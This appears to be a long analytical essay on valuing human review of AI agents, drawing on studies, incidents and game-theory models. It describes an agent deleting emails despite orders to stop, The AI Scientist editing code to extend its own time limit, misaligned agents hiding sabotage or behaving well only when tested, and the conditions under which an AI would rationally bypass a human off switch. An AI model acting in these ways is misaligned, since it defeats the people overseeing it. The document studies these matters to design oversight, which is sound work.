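A firm will rarely know h, the rate at which a misaligned agent does harm. Suppose it splits its 5% probability of misalignment equally between an agent that does harm once in 1,000 changes and one that does harm once in 100,000. After 10,000 clean reviews, p is about 3.2%, and nearly four-fifths of that is for the agent that rarely does harm. The clean reviews have lowered the firm's estimates of both p and h, and the remaining probability is mostly for misalignment that further reviews would also be slow to find.

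Reviews of high-stakes decisions are much more informative if those are the decisions in which a misaligned agent would do harm. If it would do harm in every one, ten clean reviews would lower p to about 1.2%, slightly lower than 10,000 routine reviews did in the first row. But a live payment system is a bad place to test this, so developers simulate high-stakes tasks instead.

### Testing an AI that cannot recognise a test

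*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models when simulated tasks can expose a misaligned AI. A principal decides whether to deploy an AI that is misaligned with probability π, which corresponds to p. In each task the AI takes either a good action or a bad one. In deployment, the principal gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one, while a misaligned AI gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Actions in tests have no direct payoff, and if the principal never deploys the AI, everyone gets zero.

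If the AI can tell when it is being tested, an aligned AI and a misaligned AI both take the good action in every test, and the misaligned one switches to the bad action once it is deployed. The principal therefore learns nothing from testing, and π does not change.

Now suppose that the AI cannot tell a test from the real task and remembers no earlier tasks. A developer might arrange this by resetting it to the same state each time. The AI must then behave the same way, or mix good and bad actions in the same proportions, in tests and in deployment. A misaligned AI that always acts well will pass the tests but lose 1 in deployment, which is worse for it than never being deployed. If it always acts badly, it will fail the first test. Its best plan is therefore to choose randomly between good and bad actions.

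Take R = 1 and a principal who deploys the AI only after a perfect score in N tests. If a misaligned AI takes the good action with probability g, its expected payoff is

gᴺ × (1 − 2g),

the chance of passing every test multiplied by its average payoff once deployed. With one test, the best choice of g is 1/4. A misaligned AI then passes a quarter of the time, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to 1.3%, about as far as the payment firm got with 10,000 clean reviews. With ten tests the best g is about 45%, and the chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 2,700.

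Chen and colleagues call this effect screening. They call the other effect disciplining, in which a misaligned AI that passes the tests still takes the good action 45% of the time once deployed, because it cannot tell that the tests are over. Disciplining can even make it worthwhile to deploy an AI that is known to be misaligned. To break even, the principal needs the AI to take the good action at least 1/(G + 1) of the time, and a misaligned AI will accept deployment only if it can take the good action no more than R/(R + 1) of the time. Both can gain only when R is greater than 1/G. Otherwise, the principal can do no better than screening.

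These results require an AI that cannot be sure whether it is being tested or deployed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) observes that an agent without this uncertainty may hide its intentions during testing to secure deployment. Current models probably meet the condition only partly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The low rate may be genuine, but it could also be the result of the model recognising the tests and behaving well because of that. Anthropic's risk report also acknowledges, as a limitation, that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

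Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who commits to a policy in advance can screen almost perfectly, given enough tests, even when the AI sees signals that partly reveal whether it is being tested. Screening can fail if a signal occurs only in real work, because a misaligned AI could behave well until that signal appeared. For example, a payment agent that misbehaves only after seeing evidence of real money would pass any number of tests if testers could not fake that evidence.

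The four incidents at Anthropic involved the opposite confusion, in which a real network was described to the models as simulated. If the models believed the description, then there is also a risk in keeping an AI unsure whether a system is real, because it may do things to a real system that it would do only to a simulated one.

The model also assumes that the principal recognises any bad action it sees. If testers noticed only 13.6% of bad actions, a misaligned AI with R = 1 that faced ten tests would do best to take the bad action every time. It would pass all ten tests 23% of the time, so a perfect score would lower the probability of misalignment only from 5% to about 1.2%, roughly the same reduction as from passing one well-judged test.

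### Judgements that are hard to check

Sceptics can object that no estimate of p deserves much confidence, because every estimate depends on judgements that nobody knows how to check. Researchers cannot give an AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They measure substitutes, such as its honesty on test questions or the behaviour of smaller models trained to misbehave, and then judge how well the results predict what the AI would do if it had that chance. In most sciences, later experiments expose a bad judgement of this kind, but here the first clear sign of a mistake might be the catastrophe itself.

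Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Suppose three studies of the payment agent find nothing wrong, and each had a 75% chance of exposing a misaligned agent. If the studies' failures are independent, p falls from 5% to about 0.08%, and the firm can do without the engineer. But if there is a 20% chance that the studies share a flaw that would let a misaligned agent pass them all, perhaps because it recognises them as tests, p falls only to about 1.1%, and the engineer is still worth the cost. More studies with the same possible flaw could not bring p much below 1%. The four parts of Anthropic's case may also share a flaw, since a model that concealed its aims well could mislead both those who tested it and those who drew lessons from its predecessors.

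Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts much of the objection. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. She proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that readers can judge it for themselves. Outside scientists bring different assumptions. They would also suffer from a catastrophe, but they don't share the profits that a company's employees gain from moving quickly.

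This works well against errors that come from one company's habits or incentives, because outsiders are less likely to share them. It helps less with a flaw common to every available test, although publication at least lets someone look for it. Outsiders' conclusions can also depend heavily on their access. In METR's review of Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A firm with only the public version could not have made that correction.

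## The chance that a person notices

The payment example used 13.6% for d, the engineer's chance of noticing a harmful change. That figure comes from one of three 2026 measurements of how often people catch a coding agent doing something dangerous. The results ranged from about 6% of threats caught to about 66%. With the example's other figures unchanged, the engineer would be worth about $21 per change at 6% and about $260 at 66%.

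### Three measurements

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

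With so many testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the human figure by more than about two percentage points. How well the figure carries over to real work is less certain. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer guarding a payment system. But the prompt showed the danger plainly, and a misaligned agent would presumably avoid doing that. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

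Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It built the classifier and published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default. In the same announcement, it said that business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted on his blog that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks through planted instructions.

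Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This result is consistent with the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing different work from those who used the classifier.

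The lowest of the three detection rates comes from *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), in which over 100 developers each worked with an AI agent on a coding task for around five hours. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7, and each had a hidden side task that involved sabotaging the work. 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. With about 100 people, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. In one condition, a safety monitor warned developers about the malicious code. Sabotage succeeded less often with the warnings, but 56% of developers still accepted the code.

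The highest detection rate comes from a browser game. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), the game's creator analysed over 40,000 runs, containing 409,000 timed decisions to approve or deny an AI agent's command. The average player missed about a third of the threats. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so without blocking more than one in five safe commands, and 7% approved everything.

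### Why the rates differ

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary prompts and had no reason to expect it. Someone who expects a third of commands to be attacks will read each one differently from someone who has approved forty harmless ones in a row.

Some threats were also easier to notice than others. Within the game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that accessed files outside the agent's task, such as stored credentials. They did worst on a command that ran one of the project's own scripts under a familiar name, approving it 64.7% of the time even though the history just above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside address.

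In the five-hour study, the harm was somewhere in a large body of code. The developers' comments suggested three reasons for missing it: they reviewed little of the code, they trusted the agent too much, and the agent had a plausible cover story.

Research on ordinary errors suggests that a convincing account of the work can mislead reviewers even without intent to deceive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that browses the web. In one task, users worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully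 improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Tests protect reasonably well against accidental mistakes, but much less well if the agent wrote them or knows what they cover.

A misaligned agent may disguise its harm as normal work, so the five-hour study is probably the best guide to d for hidden misalignment, and 13.6% may be too high. The two percentages understate the gap, because the developers had hours to notice the sabotage, while Anthropic's testers had a single prompt. The 13.6% is more relevant to ordinary overstepping, where the agent doesn't try to hide what it is doing.

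### Habit and fatigue

People can approve almost everything and still be paying attention. If one change in 20,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.995% of changes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is therefore compatible with careful reading. That rate is suspicious, though, because the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work. They may be reading the plans more closely than the prompts, although people also reject plans over matters of taste, which seldom arise with a single command.

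Anthropic reports that its testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. In the payment example, a fall in d from 17% to 5% would cut the engineer's value from $65 to $17 per change.

Fatigue could plausibly explain the gap between 17% and 5%, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. The gap could also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been quick and careless from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether it assigned the timing at random. The cause matters to a firm because shorter review sessions would help tired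 reviewers but not careless ones.

Players of the game improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end of a run, whatever its length. They may have been rushing as time ran out (scalex.dev).

Reviewers are poorly placed to report their own lapses in oversight. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe letting their oversight slip, but they often had not recognised it at the time. Managers can also misread repeated approval as growing trust in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that it may instead come from habit or from a need to keep work moving.

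Many users eventually remove the prompts. By Anthropic's figures, 62% have either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but contained too little information for the user to judge the command's effect.

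People who turn off approval prompts may still be overseeing the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of reviewing each action, they may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong and stopping the agent then.

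### Why rare harm is harder to notice

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), cutting the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

Signal detection theory offers an explanation, since the best threshold for refusing rises as harm becomes rarer. For example, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, about twice the engineer's in the payment example, who wants to minimize the total number of misses and false alarms should require stronger evidence to refuse when harm is rare than when it is common.

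| Share of changes that are harmful | Harmful changes refused | Sound changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.004% | almost none |

The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. When only 1 in 20,000 changes is harmful, almost any suspicious change is more likely to be sound than harmful, so approving everything comes close to minimizing the number of mistakes. That policy is terrible for the payment firm, because a miss costs it millions and a wrong refusal costs it $50. But the engineer has to argue with colleagues over each wrong refusal and may never hear about a miss.

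Experiments mostly support this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, than among novices.

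The figure of 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, and code reviewers seldom get that feedback. On the other hand, 1.8 may be too low when targets are rarer than they were in these experiments. In most of them, 2% to 5% of the items were targets, and few went below 1%. Nobody has measured the effect for code in which one change in 20,000 is harmful.

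People may also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. An engineer who stops reading after the first screen will miss a flaw on the third, even if they would have readily refused the change had they seen it. Both tendencies make d depend on how common harm is, although the formula's terms are assumed to be independent. If harmful changes became ten times rarer and d halved as a result, the benefit of the role would fall by a factor of twenty.

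The value of adding reviewers depends on how the firm combines their opinions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

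Three engineers who each notice 13.6% of harmful changes would catch only 5% by majority vote. If one refusal were enough to stop a change, they would catch about 35%, or less if they tend to miss the same changes. They would also raise more false alarms.

### Paying for attention

A firm might try to keep reviewers vigilant by paying them more when their work turns out to be correct. But the pay needed rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm may then rationally limit its use of AI, go without a reviewer and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a worse system that keeps people alert.

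The arithmetic is short. Let ε be the AI's error rate, and suppose a firm pays a reviewer w for each decision that turns out correct. A reviewer who approves everything is right with probability 1 − ε. Careful reading catches a share d of the errors, so it raises that probability by ε·d and the reviewer's expected pay by w·ε·d. If careful reading costs the reviewer x in effort, it is worth their while only when

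w ≥ x / (ε·d).

Suppose careful reading takes $1 of effort and catches half the errors. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong, w must be at least $200 per decision, and if 1 in 1,000 is wrong, it must be at least $2,000. In the payment example, where 1 change in 20,000 is harmful, w must be at least $40,000. The firm would pay that amount for nearly every change, since nearly every change is correct, to prevent part of an expected loss of $500.

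Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. A reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and the firm sees only whether the results are correct. If pay is a linear function of the number of correct results, and the reviewer values each extra dollar equally, then sustaining any given minimum of effort requires an expected payment of at least

C / ε,

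where C is a constant that depends on the minimum. Halving the AI's error rate doubles this bound. The theorem also covers a firm that checks only a random sample of the work and pays for the correct items in it.

Yin and colleagues prove that for any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment must still grow without limit as ε approaches zero. This includes more sophisticated schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers. However, the guaranteed growth is much slower. With the same kind of reviewer, the bound is C·log(1/ε), which only about doubles as the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20,000, while the linear bound grows 200-fold.

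The proofs assume that pay cannot fall below zero. A reviewer who owed the firm $40,000 for each error they let through would have the same incentive as one who earned $40,000 for each correct decision, and the firm would pay far less, but few people would sign such a contract. The model also leaves out every motive except money and effort. An engineer who will be woken at night when the payment system fails has another reason to read carefully, though it may be a weak one if the harm is a backdoor that nobody finds for years.

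### Planted test cases

Yin and colleagues' remedy is for the firm to plant errors. With probability ρ, it replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong, and it pays the reviewer a bonus b for catching the error. Careful reading then raises the reviewer's expected pay by at least ρ·d·b, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With the same $1 of effort and the same chance of catching an error, planting errors in 2% of changes requires a bonus of $100. The reviewer earns it on one change in 100, so the firm pays an average of $1 per change, however rare real errors become. The firm must also pay for creating the planted changes, and ensure that none goes live when the reviewer misses it.

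Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases without checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look exactly like its other mistakes, or altering its current output in a plausible way. The disguise can be imperfect as long as reviewers can never be certain whether a case is planted before they check it. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into finding a mistake, so even one that is easy to correct keeps the reader alert.

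Planted cases may also work without a bonus, by changing what reviewers expect. Many countries already require a version of this at airports, where a system adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the experimenters added 50 planted trials to 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

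The gain can come with more false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a contest on a medical crowdsourcing app in which 290 people judged images of blood cells and received feedback on a third of them. In every version of the contest, 20% of the other images were cancerous. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, so a second reader may sometimes do as well.

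Planted cases help people notice only what resembles those cases, which is a harder problem for hidden misalignment. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking suggested that the features of the letter people had seen most often drew their attention. A firm can reuse its agent's past mistakes as planted cases, but it has no past acts of hidden misalignment, so it has to guess what they would look like. A wrong guess could train its engineers to look in the wrong place.

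Even so, a firm can also use planted cases to measure d. If an engineer catches 27 of 200 planted changes, the firm can be fairly confident that d is between 9% and 19% for harm of that kind. It could repeat the test after 50 reviews in a day to find out whether its own engineers tire. Ordinary reviews would not show this, however many there were, because a review that finds nothing looks the same whether there was nothing to find or the engineer missed it.

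### Detection beyond other checks

So far the engineer has been the only check. If an automated classifier also examines each change, the engineer adds value only by catching what the classifier lets through. A classifier that catches 89% of harmful changes leaves 11%. If the engineer's misses are unrelated to the classifier's, the engineer catches 13.6% of that remainder:

0.11 × 0.136 ≈ 1.5%.

The engineer's contribution is thus about 1.5 percentage points, not 13.6.

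Anthropic's counts suggest that even this is too high. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, and the testers raised the detection rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

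The picture changes if the classifier might have the same fault as the agent. One AI system checking another may share its training data, its developer or even its underlying model. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents' errors are more correlated than people's. Suppose that, if the agent is misaligned, there is a 20% chance that the classifier shares the fault and misses everything. The engineer then adds

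0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 13.6 ≈ 3.9 points.

Most of this comes from the unlikely case in which the classifier is useless. The next table applies these figures to the payment example, with the engineer's friction still at $3 per change.

| The classifier's misses | Detection the engineer adds | Value of the engineer per change |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the engineer's | 1.5 points | $3.00 |
| Overlap with the engineer's as in Anthropic's study | 0.6 points | −$0.70 |
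| Unrelated, with a 20% chance of a shared fault | 3.9 points | $12.70 |
| Overlap, with a 20% chance of a shared fault | 3.2 points | $9.70 |

With a good classifier in place, employing the engineer roughly breaks even, and the overlap measured in Anthropic's study is enough to make the role lose money. But a small chance that the agent and the classifier share a fault would justify the role again. With that overlap, the engineer breaks even if the chance is about 1.4%. If the engineer would notice only 6% of well-concealed harm, as in the five-hour study, the break-even chance is about 3.3%. A firm would struggle to show that the risk is lower than either figure when the same company makes both the agent and the classifier.

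A classifier's rate can also differ from 89%. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Other automated permission systems have missed some cases in which an agent exceeded deliberately ambiguous instructions, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). A person adds more when the classifier is weaker on the decisions a firm cares about.

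All these calculations assume that the engineer can reject changes the classifier has allowed but cannot approve changes it has blocked. If the engineer made the final decision and accepted 56% of the harmful changes that the classifier flagged, as developers did despite the monitor's warnings in *Coding With "Enemy"*, the two together would catch only about 41% of harmful changes, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

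## The power to act after noticing

An engineer who notices a harmful change must still stop it or repair the damage. Some people who could act don't. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, some developers accepted code despite a monitor's warnings. The payment example set the power to act, a, at 0.8, meaning that an engineer who notices the change averts 80% of the harm.

Four things determine a: the time left before the harm happens, the engineer's authority to stop the agent, a working means of stopping it, and how much of the harm people can undo. Let S be the chance that the engineer stops the harm in time. It is the chance that enough time remains, multiplied by the chance that the engineer has the authority and uses it, multiplied by the chance that the means works. Let U be the share of the harm that people can undo if the stop fails. Then

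**a = S + (1 − S)·U**

If time, authority and means each have a 90% chance of being in place, S is about 73%. If the firm could also undo a quarter of the damage, a is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.8. The table starts from these figures and changes one or two at a time.

| Situation | S | U | a | Value of the engineer per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the payment example | 73% | 25% | 0.80 | $51 |
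| Nobody can undo the harm | 73% | 0% | 0.73 | $47 |
| The engineer must ask a manager, who agrees half the time | 36% | 25% | 0.52 | $33 |
| Enough time remains in only one case in ten | 8% | 25% | 0.31 | $18 |
| Enough time remains in one case in ten, and nobody can undo the harm | 8% | 0% | 0.08 | $2.50 |

Being able to undo harm adds less than $5 per change when the engineer usually acts in time, but about $16 when they usually act too late. How much time they have depends on the form of the role. Under approval, they nearly always have enough, while under a veto they have only as long as the act takes. Under sampling, the act is already complete, so a equals U.

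### Four components of oversight

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They divide effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret what the system does, including its intermediate steps.
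- Control: the user can direct the system, for example by limiting the tools and data it may use.
- Intervention: the user can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the system before errors compound.

Knowledge and observation mostly affect d, while control and intervention mostly affect a. But Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In the systems they observed, builders tended to emphasise intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. A firm that buys such a system may get a high a but a low d, and so little benefit.

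In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data to represent all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. The answer happened to be close enough to the true one to pass, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. Since this was a test, the researchers could discard the result and lose almost nothing. If they had already published it and other laboratories had built on it, discovering the shortcut would have prevented much less harm.

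Passi and Singh also recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, require it to repeat its work or contest an output before anyone relies on it. A reviewer who has to find out during an emergency whether they may shut something down loses some of the time available to act. The fieldwork consists of detailed cases, which show how *a* can be low but don't give a typical value.

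### An agent that ignored its user

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work around the clock. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, but it began deleting emails anyway.

A screenshot on Willison's blog (2026) shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordering it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

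Yue had noticed the problem and had full authority over her own inbox, but her means of stopping the agent failed, and emails were disappearing while she looked for another. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete them. The agent's commands referred to moving emails to the trash, from which people can often recover them, so U may have been high.

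This was probably an ordinary error. Yue explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and that it lost her original instruction when it did. The agent did not need a hidden aim to be hard to stop, because her later messages could stop it only if it interpreted them correctly and followed them. Killing the processes worked without its cooperation.

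A limit that an agent can change has a similar weakness. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it should have shortened the experiments. A firm can depend less on the agent's behaviour by putting both the stop command and the limits where the agent cannot reach them.

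### Withdrawing a whole model

Killing the processes on Yue's computer stopped one copy of one agent, whereas withdrawing a model stops every copy that its provider hosts. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a US government order under export controls.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

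The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone but kept its other models available. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1.

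The government was worried about misuse by people, and nobody had accused the models of hidden misalignment. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It complied with the order but objected that a narrow flaw like this should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

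The episode shows that a provider can quickly withdraw a model from all its users, at least when the model runs on servers the provider controls and does not resist. It would be much harder to withdraw a model whose parameters people had already downloaded. The authority here came from a government, and a single reviewer has nothing comparable. Withdrawal was also imprecise, since an order about foreign nationals cut off Americans too. The models had been on the market for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on them. Withdrawal also cannot reverse what a model has already done, which may be a great deal if many copies were running.

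For the payment firm, withdrawing the agent could still be worth far more than stopping one act. Suppose the engineer catches a change so plainly deliberate that the firm becomes certain the agent is misaligned. Stopping that change averts $8 million of harm. Even with the engineer reviewing, each further change would carry an expected loss of about $8,900. At 1,000 changes a day, withdrawing the agent would therefore avert another $8.9 million in expected losses every day.

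Evidence is seldom that clear, and withdrawing a sound agent loses the work it would have done. If each sound change is worth $1,000 to the firm, withdrawal pays only when the probability of misalignment exceeds about 11%. If a substitute that the firm fully trusted could provide $900 of that value, withdrawing a sound agent would cost only $100 per change, and the threshold would fall to about 1.1%. A firm that keeps a substitute ready can therefore act on much weaker suspicion.

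### The off-switch game

None of these cases involved an AI that was trying to keep people from stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI would have a reason to do that. Their game has two players, a person and an AI. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering a single act, which might be good or bad for the person, and it moves first. It has three options:

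1. It can act at once and bypass the person. Both players then receive whatever the act is worth to the person.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives both players zero.
3. It can propose the act and wait. The person then either allows the act, with the same result as in option 1, or switches the AI off, which gives both players zero.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. The AI knows these probabilities but not which case it is in. If it acts at once, the expected payoff is

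0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

If it waits, and the person always recognises a bad act and refuses it, the expected payoff is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The AI therefore does better by leaving the person's veto in place. It wants what is good for the person, and the person's decision contains information about what that is. If the person allows the act, the AI loses nothing by waiting. If the person refuses, the act would have done harm, so being switched off serves the AI's goal better than carrying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly the best option whenever the person chooses rationally and the AI thinks the act could be either good or bad.

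The result holds only if the person's refusals are related to the act's value. A veto that blocked half of all acts at random would lower the expected payoff from 4.5 to 2.25, and the AI would have good reason to avoid it.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. The next table gives the expected payoff for a reviewer who, like the engineer in the payment example, catches 13.6% of bad acts.

| Veto | Bad acts blocked | Good acts blocked | Expected payoff | Change from acting at once |
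|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4.50 | none |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9.50 | +5.00 |
| Weak, with few false alarms | 13.6% | 2% | 4.99 | +0.49 |
| Weak, with more false alarms | 13.6% | 10% | 4.23 | −0.27 |

The weak veto stops being worthwhile once the reviewer blocks more than about 7% of good acts. Beyond that point, even an AI devoted to the person's interests would do better to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler pressing it would be almost no evidence about whether the car was driving badly.

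They also derive a general formula for the case where the AI's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing an act rises with its value, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The first part is large when the AI is very unsure and the person responds to the act's real value. The second part is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the AI at random.

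Developers should not make an AI as unsure as possible, because an AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants will do its job badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grew with the number of actions the AI could choose from. Their model is also limited because it treats the person's decision as the AI's only source of information about what is good. If the AI could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

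### An AI that is certain of the wrong objective

Suppose the AI is certain that the act is worth +10, when it is really worth −100. It then values acting at once at 10, but waiting for a person who wrongly refuses 2% of good acts at only 9.8. The AI treats any refusal as a mistake, so it has a reason to bypass the person even though the person should refuse. If it believed the person never made mistakes, it would expect no refusal and would be indifferent between acting and waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, under several models of human error, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

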